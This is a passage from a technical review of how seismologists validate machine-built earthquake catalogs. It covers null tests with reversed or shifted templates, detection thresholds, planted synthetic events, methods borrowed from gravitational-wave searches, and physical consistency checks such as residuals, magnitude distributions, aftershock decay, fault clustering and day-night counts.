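Real-time monitoring is harder because the moment of interest is always at the end of the record. Liang and colleagues give a second guarantee for this case, but it holds only if each record's dependence on its past fades quickly. They tested the method on 100-day stretches of Nvidia and AMD share prices, taken from unrelated periods so that any detection would be false. False positives stayed under control in the middle of a stretch. On the last day, they were far too common when the method was applied to prices, which drift for long periods, but not when it was applied to daily returns.

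### Running templates backwards

With only one station, there is no second record to shift. Slinkard, Schaff and colleagues (2014), in *Multistation Validation of Waveform Correlation Techniques as Applied to Broad Regional Monitoring*, reversed the templates instead. An earthquake recording typically starts abruptly and fades slowly, so a reversed recording should not match real earthquakes. But it has the same length and mix of frequencies as the original, so random noise should match both about equally often. Slinkard and colleagues confirmed that forward and reversed templates gave the same distribution of correlations during quiet periods.

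Slinkard and colleagues ran each reversed template over three years of recordings from central Asia and found the correlation value at which it would have produced three detections. They used that value as the threshold for the forward template, with an expected false alarm rate of one a year. At one station, the thresholds ranged from 0.16 to 0.63. A single threshold for all templates would have missed many of the best signals and admitted many false detections from the poorest templates. They also found that an existing formula, which assumes noise follows a bell curve, gave far more false alarms than it predicted.

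At one false alarm per template per year, the 811 templates at that station would be expected to produce 2,433 false detections in three years, compared with 5,110 events from the region that analysts had listed as seen there. Requiring a second station to detect the same event removes nearly all of these false detections. The reversed templates produced 1,098, 422 and 3,408 detections at the three stations, but two stations agreed on the origin time to within 4 seconds only once. The two templates involved came from places 1,883 kilometres apart, so even that match would fail a simple check on location. If false alarms at different stations were independent, about 0.5 such matches would be expected by chance, so finding one is unremarkable.

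For their final results, Slinkard and colleagues raised every threshold by 0.05, and the reversed templates then produced no detections. This is good evidence against false alarms from noise, but much weaker evidence against false alarms from other earthquakes. Ganter, Sundermier and Ballard (2018), in *Alternate null hypothesis correlation*, state that when template matching covers a large region or the whole world, its false alarms come from earthquakes in other places, not from noise. A forward template can match an earthquake at a similar distance in another direction, because both recordings start abruptly and have a similar gap between waves. A reversed template has neither feature, so the null test tends to miss these false alarms along with the true events. Slinkard and colleagues acknowledge the problem and rely partly on other stations to catch these false alarms.

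### Thresholds and pure noise

Many studies set the threshold from the scatter of the correlation values themselves, using the median absolute deviation (MAD). To calculate it, a program finds the median correlation, measures how far each value lies from that median, and takes the median of those distances:

MAD = median(|C − median(C)|)

The program then reports a detection wherever C exceeds a chosen multiple of the MAD. The MAD is suitable because a few real earthquakes with very high correlations would inflate a standard deviation but barely change a median. If the values of C follow a bell curve, the MAD is 0.67 standard deviations, so a threshold of 8 MAD is 5.4 standard deviations.

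The multiple varies between studies. Muir, Fernando and Barrett (2023), in *False positives are common in single-station template matching*, give about 7 as typical for a single three-component station. *Deep learning for seismic phase detection and picking in the aftershock zone* (2019) uses 9 for correlations combined over several stations after the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake, and Ross and colleagues released their Southern California catalog at two thresholds. The Wenchuan study searched one day of data, sampled 20 times a second, using templates from more than 6,500 events, and detected roughly 1,300 events. If the correlations followed a bell curve, noise would exceed 9 MAD at most about seven times that day. Real noise produces extreme values more often than a bell curve does, so this estimate is optimistic.

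Muir and colleagues measured the false alarm rate by simulation. They generated pairs of unrelated random records with no events and filtered them as a seismologist would. Then they slid a short piece of one record, the template, along 100 days of the other. They repeated this 32 times for each of nine combinations of filter and template length.

In the worst case, which used frequencies of 0.1 to 1.6 hertz and a 20-second template, the highest correlation passed 7 MAD within a day and 8 MAD after about 100 days. InSight, NASA's single-station seismometer on Mars, operated for 1,480 days. At that rate, one template would produce about 15 false matches at 8 MAD over the mission, and 100 templates about one a day.

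The result also applies to the higher frequencies often used to study small earthquakes. Random noise looks the same on any timescale, so the simulation is equivalent to searching 10 days of data with a 2-second template at 1 to 16 hertz. One template would give a false match about every 10 days, and 100 templates would give about 10 a day.

The same multiple of the MAD can be far too strict in another setting. A correlation can never exceed 1, so the highest possible multiple is 1 divided by the MAD. Muir and colleagues found that this maximum was only about 5 for a 5-second template and frequencies of 0.1 to 0.4 hertz. A threshold of 7 times the MAD would therefore reject even an exact copy of the template.

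These false alarm rates are a lower bound because the random noise contained nothing that repeats. Real recordings contain cars, electronic glitches and other signals with recurring shapes, and some templates include these signals too.

Using many stations makes false matches less likely. A false event has to reproduce the right pattern of arrival times across the network, and a glitch at one station contributes little to the average. The multiple matters here too. Averaging reduces the scatter of random noise, but it also reduces the MAD, so for purely random noise a fixed multiple gives about the same false alarm rate however many stations there are. The advantage is that real earthquakes stand out more, which leaves room for a higher threshold. The idealised earthquake described earlier, averaged over 30 channels, was nearly 11 standard deviations above the noise. That is about 16 MAD,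 so a threshold of 12 would still catch it and would exclude almost all random matches. (Noise that affects all the stations together, as can happen when they are close to one another, would still get through.)

Gaps in the data can make a detection threshold too low. In AI4EPS's *Demonstration of a common issue encountered in template matching*, three quarters of the stations have no data for 11 hours of a day. Each missing station contributes a correlation of zero, so the average correlation varies about half as much as usual during the gap. This lowers the standard deviation for the whole day to about 81% of its normal value. A threshold of 8 standard deviations then equals only about 6.5 standard deviations for the hours with complete data, which makes false detections more likely. A threshold based on the MAD would fall further, to about 71% of its proper level. AI4EPS recommends a threshold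 that changes with time.

The choice of noise matters especially when a claim depends on very small events. *Effects of stochastic and natural seismic noise* (2026) uses noise from a random number generator to test small events detected before the Kamchatka earthquake of July 29, 2025. It concludes that the events are statistically significant and suggests that growing activity of this kind might help predict earthquakes. The simulation is evidence that random fluctuations did not produce the detections, but it cannot rule out a recurring local signal that also became more common, because generated noise contains no such signals.

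Recorded noise is more realistic, but it may contain earthquakes that nobody noticed. Aguilar Suarez and Beroza found them in all four collections of noise recordings they checked, at rates from 0.008% of examples in one to 1.92% in another. If a detector reported earthquakes in 2% of the recordings in the latter collection, nearly all of those detections could be real. Counting them as false alarms would make the detector look worse than it is, while noise that is too simple has the opposite effect.

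Sometimes a past quiet period can be used to measure false alarms. Kitov, Bobrov and Rozhkov (2021), in *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation*, searched for aftershocks of North Korea's underground nuclear tests, many of them too faint for analysts to confirm. Their templates came from aftershocks of the fifth and sixth tests. They ran the same method on recordings from January 2009 up to the fifth test in September 2016, a period in which analysts had listed no events at the site apart from the explosions. The method found five events, which Kitov and colleagues interpret as aftershocks of the third and fourth tests. Even if all five were false alarms, the rate would be less than one a year.

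### Planting known earthquakes

Null tests measure false alarms but not missed earthquakes. To measure recall, a researcher takes clear recordings of known earthquakes, reduces their amplitude, and adds them to continuous noise at times withheld from the detector. A magnitude 2 earthquake at a tenth of its original amplitude stands in for one of magnitude 1. The researcher then runs the whole process, from picking to location, and counts how many planted events appear in the catalog. Repeating this for different magnitudes and noise levels gives recall for each combination.

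Suppose a researcher plants 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 0.5 in midnight noise and 1,000 in noon noise, and the detector recovers 45% of the midnight set and 30% of the noon set. If the real catalog lists 90 earthquakes of that size around midnight and 60 around noon, after subtracting the expected false alarms, dividing by these recovery rates gives an estimated true number of 200 for each period. The apparent difference between night and day would come entirely from noise. Tan and colleagues found a difference of about this size in the Italian catalog, and a planted-event test could check their explanation for it.

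*CRED* (2018), which introduced a neural network for detecting earthquakes, includes an early test of this kind. It mixed 500 clear earthquake recordings with 500 artificial pulses to make 8.4 hours of data, then compared three detectors at different noise levels. The network found every earthquake at signal-to-noise ratios of 12 decibels or more, where the earthquake is at least four times as strong as the noise. At 7 decibels it found 80%. Conventional energy detection found 27%, and template matching found 3%. The network produced no false positives at any noise level.

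Those results are less impressive than they seem. The artificial pulses were Ricker wavelets, which are short, smooth and symmetrical, so rejecting them shows little about whether the network would reject signals from trucks or quarry blasts. Template matching had only two templates, and most of the planted earthquakes were not near either one. At 7 decibels an earthquake is still more than twice as strong as the noise, so an analyst could probably see it, and these figures cannot establish recall for earthquakes too faint to see.

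Synthetic earthquakes can also be too simple. *A computer vision-based approach to clean seismic catalogues* (2025) describes the difficulty of reproducing the complexity of real seismograms as the main limitation of synthetic training data. A detector may easily find a simple synthetic signal but miss a real one of the same size, whose waves have scattered and overlapped before reaching the sensor. The study therefore converts real and synthetic recordings into a form in which they look more alike, and takes its noise from a week of real recordings. Planting copies of real earthquakes avoids much of the problem, but the detector must not have used those earthquakes as templates or training examples. The copies are also limited to kinds of earthquake that somebody has already found.

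Researchers can plant picks instead of waveforms when they want to test only the associator. *Benchmarking seismic phase associators* (2025) calculates arrival times for synthetic earthquakes, adds random timing errors, and adds false picks numbering 30%, 100% or 300% of the real ones. The study lists several ways its basic scenarios are too easy. Every station that records an earthquake has both a P and an S pick, timing errors may be larger in practice, and the earthquakes are scattered at random instead of clustering along faults. It then runs harder tests with more missed picks, larger timing errors and earthquakes outside the network.

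*FA-Agent* (2026) tests an AI agent that marks the first arrival of waves from an artificial source in mountain surveys. To preserve more of the difficulty of real data, it combines synthetic signals, whose arrival times are known exactly, with noise from real surveys. The noise traces stay in their original order, which preserves patterns that extend across neighbouring receivers. One test uses noise from a recording that appears nowhere else in the study, and its first arrivals are weak or invisible and followed by stronger waves. This tests whether the agent leaves the arrival unmarked or picks the wrong wave. The agent was not given the answers or told how the data had been made, and its instructions were the same as for real surveys.

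### How gravitational-wave searches use both methods

Gravitational-wave astronomers have developed null tests and planted-event tests further than seismologists. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space produced by events such as the merger of two black holes. Nobody can perceive these waves directly, and for most mergers there is no other observation. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has detectors in Washington State and Louisiana, about 3,000 kilometres apart.

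LIGO made the first detection, named GW150914, in September 2015. *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (2016) describes a search that compared the data with about 250,000 calculated waveforms. A real wave crosses both sites within about 10 milliseconds, so if one site's record is shifted by more than that, any coincidence between the two records is a false alarm. The researchers repeated the shift on the order of 10 million times, which turned 16 days of data into the equivalent of 608,000 years of data containing only false alarms.

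None of those false alarms was as strong as GW150914, so the shifted data could give only an upper limit on how often noise would produce such a signal. The search had divided its candidates into three classes, which gave it three chances of a false alarm, so the researchers divided 608,000 years by 3. This put the false alarm rate below one in 203,000 years, and the chance of such a false alarm in 16 days below about 2 in 10 million. *Binary Black Hole Mergers in the first Advanced LIGO Observing Run* (2016) later used three times as much data and lowered the limit to about one in 1.7 million years. The second-strongest candidate in the original search was much less certain. Noise would produce one like it every 2.3 years, so there was a 2% chance of seeing one in 16 days.

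*Observing gravitational-wave transient GW150914 with minimal assumptions* (2016) describes a separate search that checked whether the noise was stationary. It compared false alarm rates for different shifts and different parts of the observing period and found no sign that either mattered. Seismologists could run the same check on an aftershock sequence, where the assumption would often fail. The shifted data also showed that short glitches called blips, which simulated random noise would not have contained, caused many of the strongest false alarms. The search put signals of that shape in a separate class so that they would not make other candidates look less significant.

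Time shifting can overestimate the false alarm rate when the data contain real signals. *GW150914* (2016) explains that after the records were shifted, the wave recorded at one site paired up with noise at the other, which added strong false alarms to the null test. One signal in 16 days does little harm, but frequent signals can raise the estimated rate so much that the search rejects real events.

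Chan, Cannon and colleagues (2020) used planted signals to measure this effect in *Improving the background estimation technique in the GstLAL inspiral pipeline*. They added a simulated merger of two neutron stars every 20 seconds to a week of LIGO data, and 20,592 of these fell at times when the detectors were working. At a threshold of one false alarm in 30 days, the search recovered 10.6% of them with the standard method of estimating false alarms and 33.9% with time-reversed templates. The planted signals had been contaminating the null test, and reversing the templates largely prevented that.

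At a realistic rate of four signals in a week, the new method did not significantly change overall sensitivity, although it recovered one planted signal that the standard method had classified as noise. The extreme version of the experiment, with one event every 20 seconds, is unrealistic for gravitational waves but more relevant to earthquakes, because the machine catalog for Central Italy averages one every 35 seconds.

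By 2026 the list had grown to 390 candidates, each with at least an even chance of being real according to at least one search program. *GWTC-5.0* (2026), from the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations, adds 161 of these from observations between April 2024 and January 2025. In a stricter group of 104, each candidate has a false alarm rate below one a year in at least one program. The collaborations estimate this group's purity, or precision, at about 0.88, so about 13 of the 104 may be noise.

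The live alerts from the same period offer a rough check on the false alarm rates. Programs sent 114 high-significance alerts, using a threshold of one false alarm in 30 days for all the searches together. Over 293 days, that would allow up to about 10 false alarms. The collaborations later withdrew 9 alerts, none of which reappeared when they reanalysed the data.

Different programs can give the same candidate very different false alarm rates. For a candidate from July 2024, one program estimated a rate of less than one in 100,000 years, while another estimated 3.5 a year. The programs estimate noise differently and make different assumptions about which signals to expect. A false alarm rate therefore depends on the program that calculated it, and a very low rate does not guarantee that the candidate is real.

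Astronomers also plant simulated signals to measure how sensitive each search is to different kinds of merger. The results depend on the waveforms they plant. According to the companion paper on methods, also titled *GWTC-5.0* (2026), all the waveform models used to analyse the catalog's candidates assume nearly circular orbits. Astronomers can't use signals planted from those models to measure how many mergers with elongated orbits a search would miss. Such mergers are probably a small percentage of the total, but independent analyses have found evidence of elongated orbits in a few detected signals.

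## Testing new detections against the physics of earthquakes

Null tests and planted events measure how a detector behaves on altered data. Seismologists can also test the finished catalog, without an analyst having to see each event, because earthquakes follow patterns that noise usually does not. Seismic waves reach distant stations later than near ones, small earthquakes outnumber large ones by a fairly steady factor, aftershocks become less frequent with time, and earthquakes happen on faults and at all hours.

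Most of these checks apply to a whole catalog, so they can show that a group of detections behaves like earthquakes, but not which detections are real. They are also weaker evidence if the software that built the catalog already used the pattern being tested to decide which detections to keep.

### Arrival times that fit one source

If a detection is a real earthquake, one place and one origin time should explain all of its picks. The residual of a pick is the difference between its time and the arrival time that the location program predicts. Seismologists usually summarise the residuals of an event by their root mean square (RMS):

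RMS = √[(1/n) Σ (observed − predicted)²]

Here n is the number of picks. Picks from a passing truck at one station and a glitch at another will rarely fit a common source, so a large RMS suggests a false detection, a bad pick or a wrong location.

A small RMS is weak evidence of a real earthquake when there are few picks. The program adjusts four unknowns, so it can often fit four picks almost perfectly even if they are unrelated. Extra picks make the test harder to pass by chance, but they also tend to raise the RMS of real earthquakes. *Machine learning event detection workflows in practice* (Woollam, van der Heiden and colleagues, 2022) compared two analysts who worked separately on aftershocks of the 2019 Durrës earthquake in Albania. On the 33 earthquakes they had in common, one analyst marked about 11 more picks per event, and that analyst's RMS was higher every time. Extra picks often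 come from distant stations, and a simple model of the rock predicts travel times over long paths less accurately, so a catalog may have small residuals simply because it contains few distant picks.

The gap between the P and S waves at a single station gives a more direct check. If the gap is Δt, the P wave travels at speed Vp and the S wave at Vs, the distance to the earthquake is

D = Δt × Vp / (Vp/Vs − 1)

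Liu and Tan (2024), in *Evaluating the performance of machine-learning-based phase pickers*, used this formula on earthquakes along the Blanco fault, under the north-east Pacific. An older catalog, made with conventional software and P waves only, put one earthquake 0.3 kilometres deep and 2.2 kilometres from the nearest station. The S wave reached that station 1.7 seconds after the P wave. Even with the slowest P-wave speed in the older catalog's own model, 4.2 kilometres a second, and a speed ratio of 2.1, the earthquake had to be at least 1.7 × 4.2 / 1.1, or 6.5, kilometres away. The older catalog's location was therefore wrong. A machine catalog put the earthquake 6.7 kilometres away.

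Arrival times cannot separate earthquakes from other single sources. *Locality-Sensitive Hashing for Earthquake Detection* (2018) reports 5,048 detections from a search for repeating signals in central California. Visual inspection found 397 of them to be false, including 30 duplicates and 18 quarry blasts. The arrival times of a blast or a duplicate can fit a single source as well as those of any earthquake.

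### Good fit that the associator builds in

Residuals in a finished catalog are small partly because the associator left out picks that did not fit a common source.

An idealised calculation shows how many false events random picks can produce. Suppose 50 stations each produce one false P pick and one false S pick every 200 seconds, at random. For each trial place and time, the associator searches every station for a P pick and an S pick within 1 second of their predicted times. Each of these 100 searches has a 1% chance of finding a false pick. If an event requires at least eight picks, the chance of a false event in one trial is about 1 in 120,000. But if the associator tries 150 places every 2 seconds, it makes 6.5 million trials a day and builds about 50 false events, in which every pick is within a second of its predicted time. Requiring ten picks would reduce this to about one false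 event every two days.

The assumed rate of false picks is not extreme. One picker that Liu and Tan tested made a pick about every two minutes at each station, and only 12% of its picks were assigned to an event. In the noisy version of Liao and Lee's benchmark, a typical 20-minute window contains 178 noise picks.

A fairer test uses picks that were not used to build the event. A researcher can leave one station out of the association and location steps, predict when the waves should have reached it, and then look for a pick at that time. A researcher can also run the associator on time-shifted records and compare the residuals of the resulting false events with those in the catalog. If the residuals are similar, the good fit in the catalog is not evidence that its events are real.

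### What quality rules removed on the Blanco fault

Liu and Tan's comparison also shows how much a catalog depends on the rules for discarding events. They ran three pickers on a year of recordings from 54 ocean-floor seismometers, using the same settings and later processing steps for each. EQTransformer was trained on land recordings. Pickblue is a version retrained on ocean-floor recordings that analysts had picked. OBSTransformer is another version, retrained on picks that several automatic pickers agreed on.

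| Stage | EQTransformer | Pickblue | OBSTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks | 1,927,529 | 7,562,153 | 14,724,390 |
| Events after association | 23,538 | 72,288 | 112,359 |
| Events after first location | 16,683 | 50,279 | 78,382 |
| Events that passed four quality rules | 4,021 | 15,818 | 27,677 |
| Events after relocation | 3,893 | 15,505 | 26,944 |

OBSTransformer produced the largest catalog, and 24% of its associated events remained at the end, compared with 21% for Pickblue and 17% for EQTransformer. Yet Liu and Tan judged its locations less reliable than Pickblue's. For earthquakes in both catalogs, its RMS was 0.08 seconds larger on average. Its catalog also contained a cluster about 20 kilometres deep that appeared in neither Pickblue's catalog nor the older one. Liu and Tan checked the recordings and found that OBSTransformer had marked the wrong P and S arrivals at the nearest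 station. The estimated location errors of these events were no larger than those of other events, so a filter based on estimated error would have kept them.

The four quality rules required:

- an RMS below 0.6 seconds
- at least 12 picks
- stations on enough sides of the earthquake that no gap between neighbouring directions reached 110 degrees
- picks at the three nearest stations

The RMS rule alone removed only about 4% of Pickblue's located events, while each of the other rules would have removed at least 40%. One would expect this if the associator had already selected events for good fit.

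Liu and Tan then rebuilt the Pickblue catalog three times, leaving out one of the last three rules each time. Without the rule on station directions, the catalog grew from 15,505 events to 17,642. Without the rule requiring a minimum number of picks, it grew to 20,154. In both cases, most of the earthquakes from the original catalog had larger residuals than before. Relocation positions events relative to their neighbours, so poorly recorded events may have worsened the locations of well-recorded ones.

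Some of the events added by dropping the minimum number of picks were in shallow parts of the fault where the original catalog had almost none. Liu and Tan compared one of these, about 1.2 kilometres deep, with another new event 4.2 kilometres below it. Their P-to-S gaps at a nearby station differed by only 0.02 seconds, so their distances from the station could differ by at most 0.2 kilometres, but their catalog positions implied a difference of 1.6 kilometres.

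Dropping the nearby-station rule produced two new clusters under one station, at depths of about 5 and 12 kilometres. One event from each cluster had almost the same gap between P and S arrivals at that station, about 1.75 seconds, so the two could not really have been 7 kilometres apart in depth. The location program had not used the nearest station's picks for either event, and the P wave arrived there 0.7 seconds off its predicted time. Liu and Tan could not find the cause.

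These events were probably real earthquakes assigned to the wrong locations. When Liu and Tan lowered the minimum number of picks from 12 to 8, the number of matches with the older catalog rose from 5,799 to 7,104, so the stricter rule had been discarding many earthquakes that a separate method had also found. Losing them may be worthwhile when mapping the fault, but it would make a count of earthquakes too low.

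### Predicting the number of small earthquakes

The Gutenberg-Richter law can be used to test the total number of earthquakes in a catalog. Suppose a routine catalog is complete down to magnitude 1.7 and lists 20,000 earthquakes above it. If b is 1, the law predicts about 25 times as many above magnitude 0.3, so a machine catalog described as complete down to 0.3 should list about 500,000. This prediction is based on the larger earthquakes, which people trust most, and the machine catalog's count can clearly fail to match it.

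The factor of 25 applies only to earthquakes above the two limits. The whole Southern California catalog grew tenfold, which is consistent with the prediction because the routine catalog already listed many earthquakes below magnitude 1.7.

With 20,000 earthquakes, the sampling error in the slope b is about b/√20,000, or 0.007, which changes the prediction by about 2%. A much larger uncertainty is whether the same slope continues below magnitude 1.7. If b were 0.9 there, the prediction would fall to about 364,000. A machine catalog with 400,000 events could therefore be missing 100,000 real earthquakes if the slope continues, or contain 36,000 false ones if b is 0.9.

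False detections and missed earthquakes can also cancel out. A catalog that misses 100,000 of the 500,000 earthquakes and adds 100,000 false detections has the right total. This is a serious weakness because both errors are most common near the detection limit. The smallest earthquakes are the easiest to miss, and false detections usually receive small magnitudes because noise has a small amplitude.

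### Why machine catalogs depart from the law

Ross and colleagues report that their Southern California catalog shows the expected relation between the size and number of earthquakes. Herrmann and Marzocchi (2021) tested this relation more strictly in *Inconsistencies and Lurking Pitfalls in the Magnitude–Frequency Distribution of High-Resolution Earthquake Catalogs* and found that it cannot be assumed to hold at small magnitudes.

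Herrmann and Marzocchi used the Lilliefors test, which fits an exponential curve, the form that the Gutenberg-Richter law predicts, to all the magnitudes above a cut-off. The test then finds the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative curves. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the law holds. They looked for the lowest cut-off at which the p-value stayed above 0.1 for five consecutive steps of 0.01 magnitude units.

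For the Southern California machine catalog, this cut-off was 3.24, the same as for the routine catalog. The common method of adding 0.2 to the most frequent magnitude gave different cut-offs, −0.1 for the machine catalog and 1.1 for the routine one. So the machine catalog's 1.6 million extra events did not extend the range of magnitudes over which it passed the strict test.

This doesn't mean that everything below 3.24 is false. Herrmann and Marzocchi found several ways in which real earthquakes can produce an irregular distribution:

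- **Mixed magnitude scales.** In catalogs of the 2019 Ridgecrest sequence, the curve jumps near magnitude 3.5, where the network's two main scales meet. Small earthquakes mostly have a local magnitude, based on the amplitude of shaking, and large ones a moment magnitude, based on the physical size of the source.
- **Uneven completeness.** Some areas have fewer stations, and the waves of a large earthquake hide many of its first aftershocks. A catalog that combines well-covered and poorly covered places and periods gradually runs short of small events.
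- **Recording and processing.** Some magnitudes in the 1992 Landers sequence were rounded to the nearest half unit. The catalog of the 2009 L'Aquila sequence has too many small events from about the second week, and Herrmann and Marzocchi suspect that the magnitudes are wrong. False detections could produce a similar surplus, so the curve alone cannot identify the cause.

The local magnitude scale also behaves differently below about magnitude 2 to 4, because rock absorbs the high frequencies that small earthquakes mostly produce. Herrmann and Marzocchi suggest calculating a moment magnitude for every earthquake, which would remove some of these irregularities.

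A catalog can also pass the test because errors from different periods cancel out. The Southern California routine catalog for 1992 to 2018 follows the law for magnitudes above about 2.5. When Herrmann and Marzocchi split it at the end of 2001, the two parts followed the law only for magnitudes above about 3.0 and 3.25. One part had too many small events and the other too few, and combining them hid both problems.

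*Correcting exponentiality test for binned earthquake magnitudes* (Stallone and Spassiani, 2025) identifies a fault in the strict test. The test requires continuous values, but catalogs usually round magnitudes to 0.1. Researchers therefore add a small random number to each magnitude, spread evenly across the rounding interval. Real magnitudes are not spread evenly within that interval, because smaller ones are more common, so the added numbers turn a smooth distribution into a series of steps. A large catalog gives the test enough data to detect these artificial steps.

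Stallone and Spassiani simulated catalogs that followed the law perfectly above magnitude 1.0. The test put the limit at 1.04 with 10,000 events but at 2.65 with a million. When they drew the random numbers from an exponential distribution instead, the test put the limit for a million events at 1.03. The flaw probably does not explain the 3.24 for Southern California, because Herrmann and Marzocchi used magnitudes given to two decimal places and found no significant distortion in simulations of up to a million events. The flaw could still make a good machine catalog with coarser magnitudes seem not to follow the law.

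The magnitude distribution can also vary within a single earthquake sequence. *Revealing the spatiotemporal complexity of the magnitude distribution and b-value* (Herrmann, Piegari and Marzocchi) reports remarkable variation during the 2016–17 sequence in central Italy. A departure from the law is therefore a reason to investigate a group of detections, but not enough to reject them.

### Aftershocks that die away

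After a large earthquake, the rate of aftershocks is roughly inversely proportional to the time that has passed. Seismologists describe this with the Omori-Utsu law:

rate = K / (t + c)^p

Here t is the time since the main earthquake, K depends on how productive the sequence is, c is usually short, and p is close to 1. If p is 1, c is negligible and K is 1,000, the rate would be about 1,000 aftershocks per day after one day, 100 after ten days and 10 after 100 days.

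False alarms from ordinary noise don't follow this decline. If the detector adds 20 a day, the three rates become 1,020, 120 and 30. The error is hard to see at first, but after 100 days two thirds of the detections are false and the curve has begun to level off. Most regions also have a steady background of earthquakes unrelated to the main one, so levelling off doesn't prove that there are false alarms. A null test can separate false alarms from background earthquakes, but a count from before the main earthquake can't, because it includes the same false alarms.

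Errors that the aftershocks themselves cause pass this check easily. If an associator splits one aftershock in ten into two events, the count is 10% too high every day and the curve keeps its shape. The same happens when a picker labels late waves from an aftershock as a new earthquake.

Real earthquakes can also fail the check. Catalogs miss many of the earliest aftershocks, so the recorded rate looks too flat in the first hours. Herrmann and Marzocchi cite an estimate of up to 28,000 missing after the 1992 Landers earthquake. Swarms have no clear main earthquake and need not decay in this way. In 2012, a swarm near Brawley, California, produced ten earthquakes above magnitude 4 in three days. Ross and colleagues found 36 more small earthquakes in the ten hours before its apparent start, so the activity built up gradually, and its mismatch with the decay law is no reason to doubt those detections.

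### Positions that gather on faults

Earthquakes occur mostly on faults, so real detections should form lines and sheets, while many kinds of false detection should scatter. Suppose fault zones cover 10% of a region and contain 95% of its confirmed earthquakes and 78% of the new detections. If false detections were spread evenly, 10% of them would fall inside the zones by chance. About 80% of the new detections would then be real, since 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10% = 78%.

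First locations are often too blurred for this. Double-difference relocation sharpens them by comparing pairs of neighbouring earthquakes recorded at the same station. For earthquakes i and j, the program tries to reduce

(tᵢ − tⱼ) observed − (tᵢ − tⱼ) predicted

Waves from two neighboring earthquakes pass through nearly the same rock, so, as *Double-Difference Earthquake Relocation* explains, some of the uncertainty about their relative locations cancels out. After relocation, the Southern California machine catalog showed the strands of the San Jacinto fault much more clearly than the routine catalog did, along with several lines of earthquakes that had not been on fault maps. Random false detections would have made the strands less clear.

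Relocation gives precise relative positions, but a whole cluster can still be in the wrong place. *TRACE* (2026), which describes an AI system for analysing earthquake sequences, makes this point about its own catalog. It also reports that relocation kept 4,714 of 6,351 associated events in one time window. Events that fit badly with their neighbours are among the most likely to drop out, so a sharp map of the remaining events provides little information about the quarter that were removed.

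This problem is more serious in template matching, where a program may give a new detection the position of the earthquake whose recording it matched. According to its manual, gempa's template-matching program *ccloc* gives a new event the location and depth of its template. In the example above, matches positioned this way would score about 95% even if all of them were noise.

Ross and colleagues relocated the detections rather than relying on inherited positions. The relocated part of the Southern California catalog is therefore better evidence, but it is not fully independent, because a detection enters the catalog when its waves resemble those of a template, and relocation then uses similar waves to position it. *Digging deeper with template matching* (2018), an earlier summary of the same project, reports that the added events are of lower quality than the templates and that treating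 the two groups differently during relocation can reduce some of the resulting problems.

A user also needs to know which events the program managed to relocate. *QTM Catalog For Ridgecrest Sequence*, a related catalog from the Southern California Earthquake Data Center, gives each event's initial and relocated positions and marks the successful relocations. It does not state where the initial positions came from, so a test of whether detections gather on faults should count only the relocated events.

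Keeping only the relocated events can make other tests unreliable. In Southern California, the relocated part of the machine catalog leaves out many events, including a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in 2010, and Herrmann and Marzocchi warn that its magnitude distribution is not representative. A catalog described in a 2025 report for the Southern California Earthquake Center (SCEC) keeps every event and labels each one with the method used to locate it. Researchers can then use the precisely located events to map faults and the full list to count earthquakes.

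More events do not always make a better map. *Insights on the dip of fault zones in Southern California* (2024) measures how steeply faults slope using an older relocated catalog of 679,495 earthquakes instead of the larger machine catalog. The older catalog covers more years, and the extra small events in the machine catalog have fewer picks and slightly less accurate positions.

### Counts by hour of day

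Noise from traffic and machinery during working hours causes more false detections and hides small earthquakes. A catalog of real earthquakes should therefore list more events at night, and one full of false detections from this noise should list more during the day.

Woollam and colleagues used the daily change in noise to check two machine catalogs of the Durrës aftershocks. Their stations were close to houses, where noise was higher by day than at night. Both catalogs had more detections at night, and the smallest events appeared around midnight. Woollam and colleagues conclude that the programs were detecting real aftershocks.

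The pattern supports that conclusion for the catalogs as a whole, but a catalog can show the pattern and still contain many false detections. Suppose a detector finds 150 real earthquakes an hour at night and 100 by day, with 10 false alarms an hour at night and 40 by day. Its catalog still lists more events at night, 160 an hour compared with 140 by day, although 29% of the daytime events are false. *Detecting Urban Earthquakes with the San Fernando Valley Nodal Array* (2025) suggests adjusting the picker's threshold through the day as noise changes, which could reduce daytime false alarms without discarding the clearer daytime earthquakes.

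Noise may not fully explain why more earthquakes are detected at night than during the day. *Cultural noise and the night-day asymmetry of the seismic activity* (2018) examines earthquakes at Vesuvius and separates the noisy part of the day from four quieter hours in the early morning and early evening. If earthquakes were spread evenly, each hour would have about 4.2% of them. The quiet daytime hours had at most 3.6% each, and the night hours at least 4.9% each. A researcher who attributed the entire difference to missed daytime earthquakes could overestimate how many were missed.

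Time of day is most useful for finding quarry blasts, which pass several of the other checks. A blast has a single source, produces clear waves, and happens in the same small area as earlier blasts, so relocation gathers the events into a tight cluster. But quarries blast during working hours. *Earthquake Arrival Association with Backprojection and Graph Theory* (2019) reports a catalog of 817,548 detections in northern Chile and examines a group of 531 near quarries and industrial sites. These clustered between noon and 9 p.m., which matches the usual blasting hours there.

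Removing every afternoon event near a quarry would also remove real earthquakes. The night-time count gives a rough idea of how many. If an area has 5 events an hour at night and 25 an hour in the afternoon, about 20 of the 25 are probably blasts, and perhaps slightly more because noise hides some afternoon earthquakes. A researcher has to check the depth and waveform of each event to find the five or so earthquakes.

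## Confirming detections with a second method

Most physical checks apply to a catalog as a whole. To check individual detections, seismologists often look for the same events with a second method. A real earthquake should leave evidence that several methods can find, while a false detection often comes from a weakness of one method.

Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence when they make the same mistakes. Suppose a machine lists 1,000 events and half are false. A second method finds 80% of the real events and wrongly accepts 2% of the false ones. It confirms 400 real events and 10 false ones, so 98% of the confirmed events are real. If the second method instead shares some of the machine's weaknesses and accepts 30% of the false events, it confirms 150 false events along with the 400 real ones, and only 73% are real. The two methods agree more often in the second case, so a high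 rate of agreement doesn't by itself show that the detections are reliable.

### What makes a second method independent

Here, two methods are independent if a false detection by one does not make the other more likely to report the same false event. Researchers can make a second method more independent by giving it different recordings, a different detection principle, or different training examples. This section lists the usual choices roughly from least to most independent.

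| Second method | What it shares with the first | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Same picker on shifted windows | Recordings, network and training data | Picks that depend on where the window starts |
| Another associator | Recordings and picks | Picks wrongly grouped into events |
| Another picker | Recordings, and often training data | Mistakes peculiar to one network |
| Template matching or waveform stacking | Recordings, and sometimes the first method's events | Picks that the full waveforms do not support |
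| Other stations | Often the software | Noise and glitches near the first stations |
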